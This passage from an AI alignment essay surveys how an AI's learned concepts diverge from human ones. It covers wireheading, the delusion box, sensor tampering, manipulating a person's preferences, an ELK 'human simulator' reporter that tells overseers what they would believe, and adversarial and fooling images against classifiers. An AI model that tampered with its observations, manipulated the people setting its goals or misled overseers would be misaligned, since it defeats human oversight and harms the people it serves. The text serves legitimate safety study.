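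To tell them apart, the AI could look at what else goes with a high score. Patients whose operations went well tend to live for years, thank the surgeon and pay more taxes. They also complain more about pain, since patients who get bad news have other things to complain about, and are more likely to develop dementia, because they live long enough. An AI that tries to preserve this whole pattern, which Armstrong calls a "web of connotations", will reject the acid. But if it preserves the pattern too strictly, it will cause some pain on purpose and press people to pay their taxes. Armstrong suggests that people tell the AI which features it may drop, and that it increase the good features only until the pattern starts to break. For example, being free of pain goes with having a good life, so the AI should reduce pain but stop before it drugs patients into permanent bliss.

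Everybody makes the same judgement about the acid, and the difficulty is getting the AI to share it. Armstrong's other example is stranger. An AI runs a company and has learned from examples to maximize the share price. It develops semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as companions and personal assistants. The government bans further production and the company collapses. But the shareholders own the only existing bears, which bring them prestige and manage their social media accounts very well, and the AI had planned this.

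Two concepts splinter in this story. The share price is zero, but the shareholders may be better off, and one can try to estimate by how much. It is harder to judge whether making the bears was acceptable. Armstrong says he would need to think more and to know what the bears can feel, and that he could decide either way. His conclusion might also depend on which comparison he thought of first, such as pets, servants or medical research on human tissue. He still thinks that people extend their values in ways that are not stupid. For example, hardly anyone would conclude that they should hack the stock ticker to display a higher price.

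### What correspondence can mean without an answer

If people have no settled view of a state s, then H(s) has no value, so the condition for correspondence, |A(s) − H(s)| ≤ ε, cannot be evaluated.

One could require correspondence only in states where people have an answer, and ask only that the AI recognize the other states. One could also define H(s) as the view people would reach after enough thought, but there may be several such views if the result depends on which comparison comes first. A third option is to replace the single number with a range. Let L(s) and U(s) be the lowest and highest values for s among all reasonable ways of extending the concept of happiness. Then A corresponds to the human concept if it lies between L(s) − ε and U(s) + ε. Any reasonable extension gives the wired body a value near zero, so an A of 50 is plainly wrong. The range may be wide for the life of a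 semi-sentient teddy bear, in which case many values of A would be acceptable.

This last definition fits best with concept extrapolation, which Franklin and colleagues propose as a response to splintering. It means extending a concept to new situations while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues call it value extrapolation when the concept is something people value. They recommend that AI systems keep learning after deployment, since no training set will cover how the world later changes.

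Armstrong explained how this might work in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. In one toy problem, photographs of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, and photographs of unsmiling people have the word "sad". An AI that learns to label them could be relying on the faces or the words. When it later sees a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should notice that the face and the word no longer match, and produce both candidates for what its reward might mean. New data is useful even without labels, because the AI can use it to learn which features can occur separately. The AI can then ask people which candidate they meant.

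Some concepts have only one plausible extension to a new setting. Energy, for example, carried over from Newton's physics to Einstein's with some adjustment. Temperature has two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of a hot day. Armstrong doesn't believe human value has a true essence to discover, and he infers that extrapolation is guaranteed neither to succeed nor to fail. He points to the claim that all men are created equal, which people eventually extended to votes for women, although its writers didn't have that in mind.

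If several candidates remain, the AI can look for outcomes that are good according to all of them. Armstrong suggests adding up the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one candidate measures liberty and another the absence of pain. World P scores 1,000 on the first and 0.001 on the second, and world Q scores 10 on both. Simple addition ranks P far above Q. With logarithms to base 10, P gets 3 − 3 = 0 and Q gets 1 + 1 = 2, so the AI chooses Q. This protects people from a world that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another, but not from something that every candidate omits.

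Filan raised a harder problem. Suppose a person wants a high bank balance, and two candidate interpretations of that goal fit everything the person has ever done. One always favors a high balance. The other favors a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps getting longer, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Past that length the two disagree completely, so no mixture satisfies both. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behavior or stated wishes hints at them, and he called mixing "more a placeholder than a full method".

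The reply works for the blockchain because its length is obviously irrelevant to what the person wants. But Filan also pointed out that a new feature can matter enormously, for example if somebody switched off everyone's consciousness. An AI that treats new features as irrelevant by default might treat the wired body as just another happy person. Armstrong granted that people use their own judgement to tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones, so the AI would already need that judgement.

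Armstrong is fairly hopeful that an AI could identify something close to the goal its developers meant. In his example, developers train an AI on videos of happy people, and the simplest explanation of its reward is that it should produce more such videos. He expects that an AI with a good model of the world would find people's actual happiness to be one of the next simplest explanations, far ahead of stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. If so, developers could rule out the videos and be left with something close to what they meant. Armstrong told Filan that he strongly believed this but had not proven it, and that it might hold only as long as nobody changes the world too much.

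## Aiming at the predicted signs of a value instead of the value

An AI that makes videos of happy people when its developers wanted happy people is an example of an old failure that researchers call wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the word to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current into the reward center of its own brain. An AI that looks after people learns how they are doing from cameras, conversations and reports. Its developers can have it aim for either the people's happiness or what the cameras and reports will show, and the choice makes little difference as long as the AI has little influence over the cameras.

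Let a be an action, s the state that results, and o everything the sensors or the people in charge will observe in that state. The first target is E[H(s) | a], the average of the human concept H over the states that might follow from a. The second is E[R(o) | a], where R(o) is a score for the observations. A sensible choice of R(o) is the average H among the familiar states in which people observe o. For example, if people who laugh over dinner usually have happiness of about 7, footage of someone laughing over dinner scores about 7. The two targets agree for any action that leaves laughter as good a sign of happiness as before. But playing old footage of laughter to the camera raises the second target without raising the first.

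The second target can go wrong even if the AI predicts everything correctly. In *The Pointers Problem*, a person ranks pictures of possible worlds, and the pictures may leave out a genocide. Say an AI has learned from such rankings that pictures score −100 if they show mass graves and 0 if they don't. A genocide has begun in a remote country, and its true worth is −100 if it continues and 0 if it stops. With made-up probabilities, the AI's options look like this:

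| Action | Genocide continues | Pictures show graves | True worth, E[H] | Predicted score, E[R] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% | 50% | −100 | −50 |
| Send peacekeepers, with reporters | 40% | 40% | −40 | −40 |
| Help the government expel all reporters | 100% | 1% | −100 | −1 |

Even if every number in the table is exactly right, an AI that aims at the score will expel the reporters while correctly predicting that the killing will go on. A better model of how news travels would only help it keep the story out more reliably. Wentworth describes the AI as optimizing whatever biases people's estimates, which here is the availability of information about bad events. He adds that this diagnosis assumes there is a real value that the estimate can differ from. That assumption seems safe for a genocide, but it is much less clear for the happiness of ghosts.

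### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this failure with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d. The box applies d to the observation the world produces and gives the agent the result. At first d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that outputs anything. The box stands for the shortcuts a real AI might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out its reward.

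Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run such an agent, but it is useful for working out what pursuing a goal perfectly would lead to.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output 1 gives an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone gives at most P × r + (1 − P), assuming a reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box certainly gives a higher expected reward once P > 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the agent will use the box if it is more than two-thirds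 sure that the box exists.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't reliably prevent this. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent judges whether it has reached its goal only from its observations, and the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If the box can fake the right observations in 3 steps and honest work takes 10, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. A third agent, which tries to predict its observations correctly, programs the box to show it something predictable.

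Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids using the box constantly, because observations it wrote itself would teach it nothing about that environment. This does little to help anyone who wants an AI to do something other than learn. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with arguments, not as rigorous theorems.

Agents that delude themselves may still cause harm. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can change the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent that already gets the maximum reward from the box then only has to protect the code that keeps the box running. In a simplified case, its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe place to use the box, which could involve hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

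### Goals about the world instead of the screen

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed a different design called an observation-utility maximizer. A reinforcement-learning agent predicts the reward it will receive, while Dewey's agent predicts what will happen and scores that future with its current scoring function. They behave differently if they can rewrite their scoring code to give everything full marks. The reinforcement learner predicts a long run of full marks and rewrites the code. Dewey's agent scores the same future with its current code, gets a low score, and leaves the code alone. If it is unsure which scoring function is right, it averages the candidates' scores, weighted by how probable each candidate is given what it has seen.

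Scoring the predicted future with a fixed function removes an agent's reason to tamper with the score, but not its reason to tamper with the observations that the function scores. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent works this way, and it still uses the delusion box. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* gives the example of an AI that is supposed to build bridges. If its scoring function looks at camera images, the AI can score well by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera.

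Hibbard's model-based utility functions address this second kind of tampering by scoring a variable that the agent infers. After enough experience, the agent's model contains one variable for what is happening in the world and another for the delusion box's output. If the goal refers to the first, reprogramming the box gains the agent nothing and stops it from observing what it is trying to affect. Hibbard compares this with his reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now.

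The design works only as well as the model does. Hibbard's example is someone who mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. His goal was about the actual state of his hair, but his model of the pistol was wrong.

### Manipulating the person who sets the goal

Hibbard's and Dewey's approaches both need someone to supply the goal, and an AI meant to pursue human values would have to learn them from people. In his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski distinguishes an easy wireheading problem from a hard one. In the easy problem, an AI gains control of its own reward button and presses it forever. Scoring plans with the present goal, as Dewey's agent does, solves this. In the hard problem, the AI learns what people want while it acts on their behalf, and it has a reason to change what they want into something easier to provide.

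For instance, suppose an AI is helping a woman who it thinks is equally likely to want to become a pianist or to be happiest watching television. It could give her a life worth 6 by her own standards if she wants the piano and 10 if she wants television. If it finds out which she wants and helps her get it, the average is 8. If it first talks her into loving television, the result is 10 every time. The second plan scores higher whenever the AI aims to satisfy whatever she ends up wanting. Her later preferences play the same role as the camera, since the AI can affect them directly.

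Demski discusses approval-directed agents as a possible solution. Such an agent takes the action that a person would approve of now and does not plan ahead to maximize approval, so it has no plan to gain approval later by changing her mind. But the developers would have to trust the AI's learned model of her approval, and a system that doesn't plan for results may be less competitive than systems that do.

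### What labeled examples can and can't rule out

Enough examples might give the AI the right target, but developers would have to think of every trick beforehand, as with the wired body. In Demski's bridge example, trainers could train a classifier on camera footage labeled as bridge-building or not, and include footage of someone putting a television in front of the camera as a negative example. But the AI keeps getting smarter while the classifier stays the same.

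The trainers do better if the classifier takes the state of the AI's world model as input instead of the footage. The AI could then reject a trick that no trainer thought of, and for the right reason, because its model contains a television and no bridge. If the AI later revises its picture of physics, the trainers can refit the classifier to the old examples.

This version still has a flaw that more examples can't fix. People did the labeling, so the concept "a situation that people labeled as bridge-building for this training set" fits the labels at least as well as "bridge-building" does. To tell the two apart, the trainers would need a positive example that nobody had labeled as positive. Demski suggests having people judge the AI's hypotheses as well as its examples, for instance by classifying imaginary worlds in which bridges are built but there are no labelers. The AI would then have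 to explain its concepts in terms that people understand, which is also a hard problem.

A learner that favors generally useful concepts would probably learn "bridge" rather than "labeled as a bridge in this training set", because "bridge" helps predict far more things. But labeling errors can favor the second concept. If a labeler mistakenly marks a pier as a bridge, "labeled as a bridge in this training set" fits that example and "bridge" does not.

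Armstrong's happy-faces problem, in which each photographed face comes with the word "happy" or "sad", tests a simpler version of the same skill, because the face and the word are both visible in the picture. A learner that solves it perfectly has separated smiles from words, but not smiles from happiness. His training set of videos of happy people is harder. The AI could take the goal to be "more happy people" or "more videos of happy people", and no video shows the difference. It has to use its understanding of where videos come from to arrive at the first goal.

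If the AI has both candidates and can't ask which one people meant, Armstrong's rule of adding the logarithms of the scores gives a tolerable result. Suppose the AI has 100 units of effort, spends x on videos and the rest on people, and each score is proportional to the effort spent on it. Then log(x) + log(100 − x) is highest at x = 50, so half the effort goes into pointless videos, but a lot of people end up happy. An AI that never formed the candidate about happy people would spend all 100 units on videos.

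### The guarded diamond and the two reporters

Another approach accepts that people will judge plans by how they look, and tries to get the AI to tell them what they can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

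Many sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so the best-looking one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would correctly predict footage of a diamond on its pedestal, and people would approve the plan. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a good enough planner could get around them, and partly because having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system is unstable.

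The predictor could hardly forecast the footage from a tampered-with camera unless its calculations took the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a second component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Trainers would use scenes simple enough for people to be confident of the answers, and hope that the reporter also answers honestly about complicated ones.

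Two very different reporters would have the same training error. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, and people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", the translator finds the diamond's location and picks the matching description. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. People judge simple scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers on them. If the AI steals the diamond in a way no person could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there.

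The simulator's answer is a version of R(o), a judgement based on what is visible. An AI that searches for plans the simulator approves will behave like the one that expelled the reporters. As with the pier, mistakes in the labels wrongly favor the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces people's mistakes.

This does not show that real training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it is plausible at first sight that translating is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe any reasonable situation in which it might go wrong.

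By that standard, none of the collected proposals succeeded. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that a contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, 56 of which won prizes totaling $274,000. One popular idea uses pairs of situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it isn't. The simulator must answer the same way in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. In the counterexample, a reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that would fit the footage, so its answers vary but need not be true.

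A cleverer proposal is to penalize sudden jumps in a reporter's answers during training. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, first in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about 2 thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts but reports that all is well in the tenth, although it is nearly the same as the ninth. The translator's answers barely change, so the penalty could favor it. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so with such a predictor the translator's answers would jump too.

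These counterexamples involve imaginary predictors, so a method that fails on one might still work well on a real network. They do show that the methods offer no guarantee. The organization's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for differences in how predictions arise. When the predictor predicts that a diamond will be visible, the usual reason is that the diamond will be there, so a prediction that arises another way is suspect even if the footage looks normal.

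### An honest AI with the wrong concept

If some such method worked, or if Hibbard's design did, the AI would aim at its own latent variable A instead of the signs. Suppose the person from the earlier example is in bed with flu. An AI that aims at the camera's record would play the camera a film of her at a wedding. One that aims at A would give this plan 2.3, the same as any other week in bed with flu, because in its model she is ill whether or not the film plays.

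The same AI gives the permanently unconscious, wired body a score of 50. It correctly predicts that she will be unconscious and that electrodes will produce the smile. It hasn't tampered with a camera, rewritten its own scoring code or talked anyone into anything, and it will describe the operation truthfully if asked. Its only error is that the result counts as happiness under A. This error is concept divergence, and none of the designs that protect the AI from its own sensors corrects it.

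An honest reporter would still help. If people asked whether she will be happy, it might rely on A and answer yes, but if they asked whether she will be conscious, it would answer no and they would reject the plan. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to very narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very capable AI. They chose the location of a diamond because it is a plain fact that people can easily talk about. The wired body is an easy case for this approach because anyone who hears about it knows to ask about consciousness. In an extreme state that nobody has imagined, the fact that matters may be one that people don't think to ask about or have no word for.

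## Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers can't search every possible state of a person for the one that an AI's happiness variable scores highest, but they can run a similar search on pictures. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture a probability, called the confidence, for each label on a fixed list. The AI variable A can be the confidence for "lion", and H is then whether people see a lion in the picture. Ordinary photographs correspond to the familiar states. An algorithm can change a picture step by step to raise the confidence, and people can then look at the result.

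### Searching for the highest-scoring picture

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for pictures that AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, would classify with high confidence. The algorithm kept the best picture so far for each category, altered one of these at random, and replaced a category's best picture whenever the altered one got a higher confidence for that category. In one version, the algorithm started from random noise and changed individual pixels. In another, a small program computed each pixel's value from its coordinates, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

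After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in its labels for the patterned pictures was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs. People who weren't told the labels would not have recognized the pictures. The median for pixel noise was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although in 45 categories AlexNet labeled at least one noise picture with at least 99% confidence. Within 50 generations, a smaller network trained on handwritten digits was labeling meaningless pictures as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence.

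The researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures because people had already made some with the same kind of drawing program on a website called PicBreeder, where visitors choose which pictures to breed from. Both people and AlexNet could recognize those pictures. When pictures were selected by AlexNet's confidence instead, the program mostly didn't produce recognizable ones.

The patterned pictures did share features with the objects AlexNet took them for. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many pictures repeated one such feature over and over, and removing some of the copies usually lowered AlexNet's confidence a little. AlexNet had learned to associate buttons with remote controls, and more buttons raised its confidence even when no remote control could have that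 many. The wired body gets its high score in the same way, by showing more signs of joy than any joyful person does.

Nguyen and colleagues tried retraining the networks to put these pictures in a new "fooling image" category. This didn't help the handwritten-digit network, even after 15 rounds and with a quarter of the training pictures in the new category. AlexNet's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the "fooling image" category. It had apparently learned to spot the drawing program's style, which is easier than learning when a picture has no object in it.

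Eleven years later, in *SPOOF* (2025), Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They also tried a much simpler search, which starts with a black picture, changes one color value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change only if the confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence, in percent, across the 1,000 categories. A query is one run of the network on a picture.

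| Network | Evolved pixel noise, 8,000 queries per category | Evolved pixel noise, 50,000 queries | One pixel at a time, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 79.5 | 98.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

AlexNet seemed fairly resistant to noise after 8,000 queries, but about six times as many queries raised its confidence to near certainty. The newest of the three networks was the easiest to fool. The simple search changed only 1% to 4% of the pixels, so the images it produced were almost entirely black.

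Gupta and colleagues also tried retraining ResNet-50 on evolved noise, after which such noise reached a median of only 2.6%. The network remained vulnerable to the one-pixel search, which still reached 99.7% when it had 150,000 queries instead of 50,000.

These results support premise 4, that high values of A lie mostly where A and H differ, but only in a weak form. Confidence can't exceed 100%, and good photographs already come close to that, so a fooling image only ties with a clear photograph of a lion, whereas the wired body scores 50 against the wedding's 8.7. The search ends in nonsense images because there are so many more of them than lion photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the region of possible pictures a network labels "lion" may be far larger than the region lion photographs occupy, since the network learned only where to draw boundaries between categories. They expected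 that a network that also estimated how likely a picture is to occur would be harder to fool, because it could discount its label for a very improbable picture.

### Patterns that really do predict the label

Most research on fooling neural networks starts from a real photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. A network may label a photograph of a lion correctly, then label it a library after a change nobody can see. Many researchers took such errors to be flukes caused by too little data or odd geometry in high-dimensional spaces.

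In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues took ordinary training pictures, chose a wrong label for each one at random, and altered the picture imperceptibly until a standard network gave it that label. Then they trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, this training set is full of errors, with dogs labeled "cat" and ships labeled "frog". But when tested on ordinary pictures with correct labels, the new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories where guessing would get 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with fewer categories.

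In a harder version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave every picture of one kind the same wrong label instead of choosing wrong labels at random. Every dog, for example, was labelled "cat", so a network that learned from shapes would call an ordinary dog a cat. The new networks still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. They can only have learned to do this from the invisible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also go with cats in ordinary photographs.

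The paper calls such patterns non-robust features. With two categories, y is +1 for one and −1 for the other, and a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to have the right sign. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst small change δ to every picture:

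E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a faint texture averages +0.2 on dogs and −0.2 on cats, and that a change too small to see can move it by 0.5. The texture helps distinguish dogs from cats, but an adversary can shift its average on dogs from +0.2 to −0.3. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that correlates with the correct label, and the labels contain no information about which features people can see.

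This is good evidence for premise 2, that many possible variables match H on familiar states and differ from it elsewhere. *Magical Categories* counted possible concepts, which left open whether real learners form such variables. Ilyas and colleagues found a variable that real networks learn, that labels ordinary pictures fairly well, and that has nothing to do with what people see. Training on more photographs of the usual kind would not remove it, because the photographs really contain it. However, networks reached only 63.3% accuracy from the invisible patterns alone, compared with 95.3% from normal training, so these patterns match H much less well than the mixture that networks normally use.

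The explanation is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network and correspond to no pattern in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network was fooled, and vice versa. They write that the field has no consensus. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some non-robust features are entangled with visible ones, which would make them less alien than they look. Premise 2 doesn't depend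 on which account is right, because all of them describe networks that match people on ordinary pictures but differ from them internally.

### Pictures that a network can't tell apart

Besides maximizing a score, researchers can find where two concepts differ by testing which pictures a network treats as the same. Metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activity that a natural picture caused at some stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it caused almost exactly the same activity. All later stages then match too, including the label.

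People sorted these pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They did well on metamers from early stages but little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages of ten vision networks. Many of the late-stage pictures looked like noise to people, though the networks recognized them as easily as the originals. Feather and colleagues ran a similar experiment with networks that recognize spoken words, and the late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

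Four of the vision networks tested had learned without labels, by training to give similar responses to different crops of the same photograph. People found their metamers just as hard to recognize as those of networks trained with labels, so the gap between humans and networks doesn't come from training networks to sort images into a thousand categories.

Other networks usually couldn't recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers either. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, found that altered pictures that fool one network often fool others. The results probably differ because networks trained on similar photographs learn similar predictive patterns, so a change to those patterns fools many of them, while the photographs put less constraint on what each network ignores. A metamer can differ from its original in anything the network it was made for ignores.

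Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built pictures that make two networks disagree. To get a picture that network 1 reads as a 7 and network 2 reads as a 3, they started from noise and raised the smallest of four probabilities, so that all four would be high: network 1's probabilities that a 7 is present and that no 3 is present, and network 2's probabilities that a 3 is present and that no 7 is present. At least one network is wrong about the resulting picture, whatever it shows, so nobody has to know the right answer beforehand.

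Thirty people viewed 720 pictures, each made using two of nine digit-reading networks, plus 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely it was that each digit was present. When the networks were the usual kind of classifier, which learns only to map pictures to labels, the pictures were often meaningless, yet both networks confidently detected a digit. Participants and networks could both indicate that no digit was present, because they gave a separate probability for each digit. Being forced to choose a label, one possible explanation for AlexNet's errors, therefore can't explain these. One network had trained on a varied set of pictures that weren't digits, and it still found digits in meaningless pictures.

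The networks that best predicted people's answers had also learned what digits look like, as Nguyen and colleagues had expected. One of them has a separate model of how each digit is drawn and finds which model best explains the picture. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small photographs of objects, the best network was a hybrid trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how natural they are. None of the networks predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did.

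The ranking changed on ordinary pictures, where the usual kind of classifier predicted people's answers better than the network that models how digits are drawn. In the second experiment, an ordinary classifier did best on such pictures. Anyone who compared the networks only on familiar pictures would have chosen one of those whose concept of a 7 diverges most easily from the human concept. Comparing two AI variables for happiness only on the wedding and the working week would be misleading in the same way.

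### Better training and better searches

Adversarial training is the standard defense against adversarial examples. At each step, an algorithm finds the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the changed picture with the correct label. In Golan and colleagues' digit experiment, pictures made to suit an adversarially trained network showed traces of real digits, and people tended to classify them as the network did. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made late-stage metamers more recognizable in every vision network they tried. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

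People still recognized these metamers much less well than natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those hardest to fool with small changes did not reliably have the most recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues explain this by noting that adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same under certain changes that people ignore, but doesn't directly teach it to notice changes that matter to people. Metamers reveal when a network misses those changes.

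Ilyas and colleagues interpret adversarial training as giving the network a human assumption, that tiny changes to the pixels don't change what a picture shows. The data alone don't contain this assumption, but for pictures it is easy to state and nearly always true. To do the same for happiness, developers would need to say which changes to a person's life leave their happiness the same. The neurosurgery in the worked example makes the smile, the voice and the brain activity that A relies on look better than ever, so assuming that only small outward changes are harmless would not be enough to exclude it.

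Changing the search can also produce recognizable images, without any further training of the network. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a common space so that a picture lands near a caption that fits it. Adjusting pixels directly to move a picture toward a caption gives a nearly perfect match in this space, but the picture looks like noise. Fort and Whitaker instead built the picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of color up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers at once while shifting the picture and adding random noise. With the caption "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", this produced recognizable volcanoes.

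Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks like CLIP contain much more information about how things look than the noise images suggest, and that adversarial images may come from searches that ignore the structure of natural images. This is the strongest evidence in this section against the pessimistic view that human and AI concepts stop corresponding under strong optimization. The images that CLIP places near "volcano" include realistic volcanoes as well as noise, so its concept isn't simply wrong, and a search can find the realistic images if something keeps it near them.

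But CLIP's score didn't keep it there, since noise scored nearly perfectly too. Fort and Whitaker kept it there by choosing a search that favors pictures with natural structure. Feather and colleagues deliberately left such aids out of their main experiments because they make the results look natural and hide how much the network's concept differs from the human one. When they added a preference for smooth pictures, recognition improved, though less than with adversarial training. For an AI that chooses states by A, the question is whether it has a preference like this and whether that preference is right in states no person has seen.

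A third approach is to search for pictures using several networks at once, so that the quirks of each one matter less. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that this generally made metamers more recognizable, although some combinations produced natural-looking pictures that were still hard to recognize. Much earlier, Nguyen and colleagues had tried an average of three networks and still found unrecognizable pictures with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

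### People and animals

If people can be fooled in the same way as image classifiers, the failure may belong to recognition in general, but the evidence is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often tell which label a machine would give a picture designed to fool it, even when the picture looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later reported that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied a lot across people and pictures. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as color, helped by having only a few answers to choose from. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell to nearly chance.

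Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether adversarial images mislead people, which is different from whether people can guess a machine's label. They found that small changes designed to fool networks influence people's judgements too. This suggests that people and networks differ in degree, but the difference may be large, since such a change can make a network confidently call an elephant a clock while a person still sees an elephant.

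Biologists have long known of stronger cases in animals. A superstimulus is an artificial object that triggers an instinctive response more strongly than the natural thing does. Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In the mid-twentieth century, Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. In Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose color and shiny, dimpled glass resemble the females' wing cases.

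The chick's response picks out its parents' bills in ordinary nests, but a painted rod triggers a stronger response than the parent does. This case is closer to the wired body than a fooling image is, because the artificial stimulus beats the natural one. It also shows that the failure isn't limited to digital networks or to training by gradient descent. But people can see how the rod resembles a bill, and how the grid of buttons resembles the object AlexNet labels it as. Nearly black pictures that ViT-B/16 labels with 99.6% confidence have no visible resemblance to the objects named by their labels.

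The comparison between people and networks is also unfair to the networks. Researchers could read every number inside them, or try 50,000 pictures per category and keep the ones that worked, which nobody has done to a person. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that people might have private metamers that no one can find without similar access to a brain. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because better training and design changes considerably reduced the networks' quirks, so a recognition system evidently doesn't need so many. Their argument seems right about the size of the gap, but it leaves open whether people have smaller versions of the same flaw. Unlike a chick that pecks at the rod, a person fooled by a picture can learn how it was made and change their mind.

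### From pictures to concepts

AlexNet is outdated, and none of the three networks that Gupta and colleagues tested is close to the AI systems people use in 2026. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have much broader training than classifiers. Fort and Whitaker report that in 2024 researchers made altered pictures that fooled the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models of the time without access to their internals, and that no defense has yet worked at large scale. According to *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), training on huge unsorted collections from the web leaves these models with accidental associations, so adding a symbol or unrelated text to a picture can change the label they give it. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) reports that adding structured noise made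 models call real photographs "generated" and generated ones "real".

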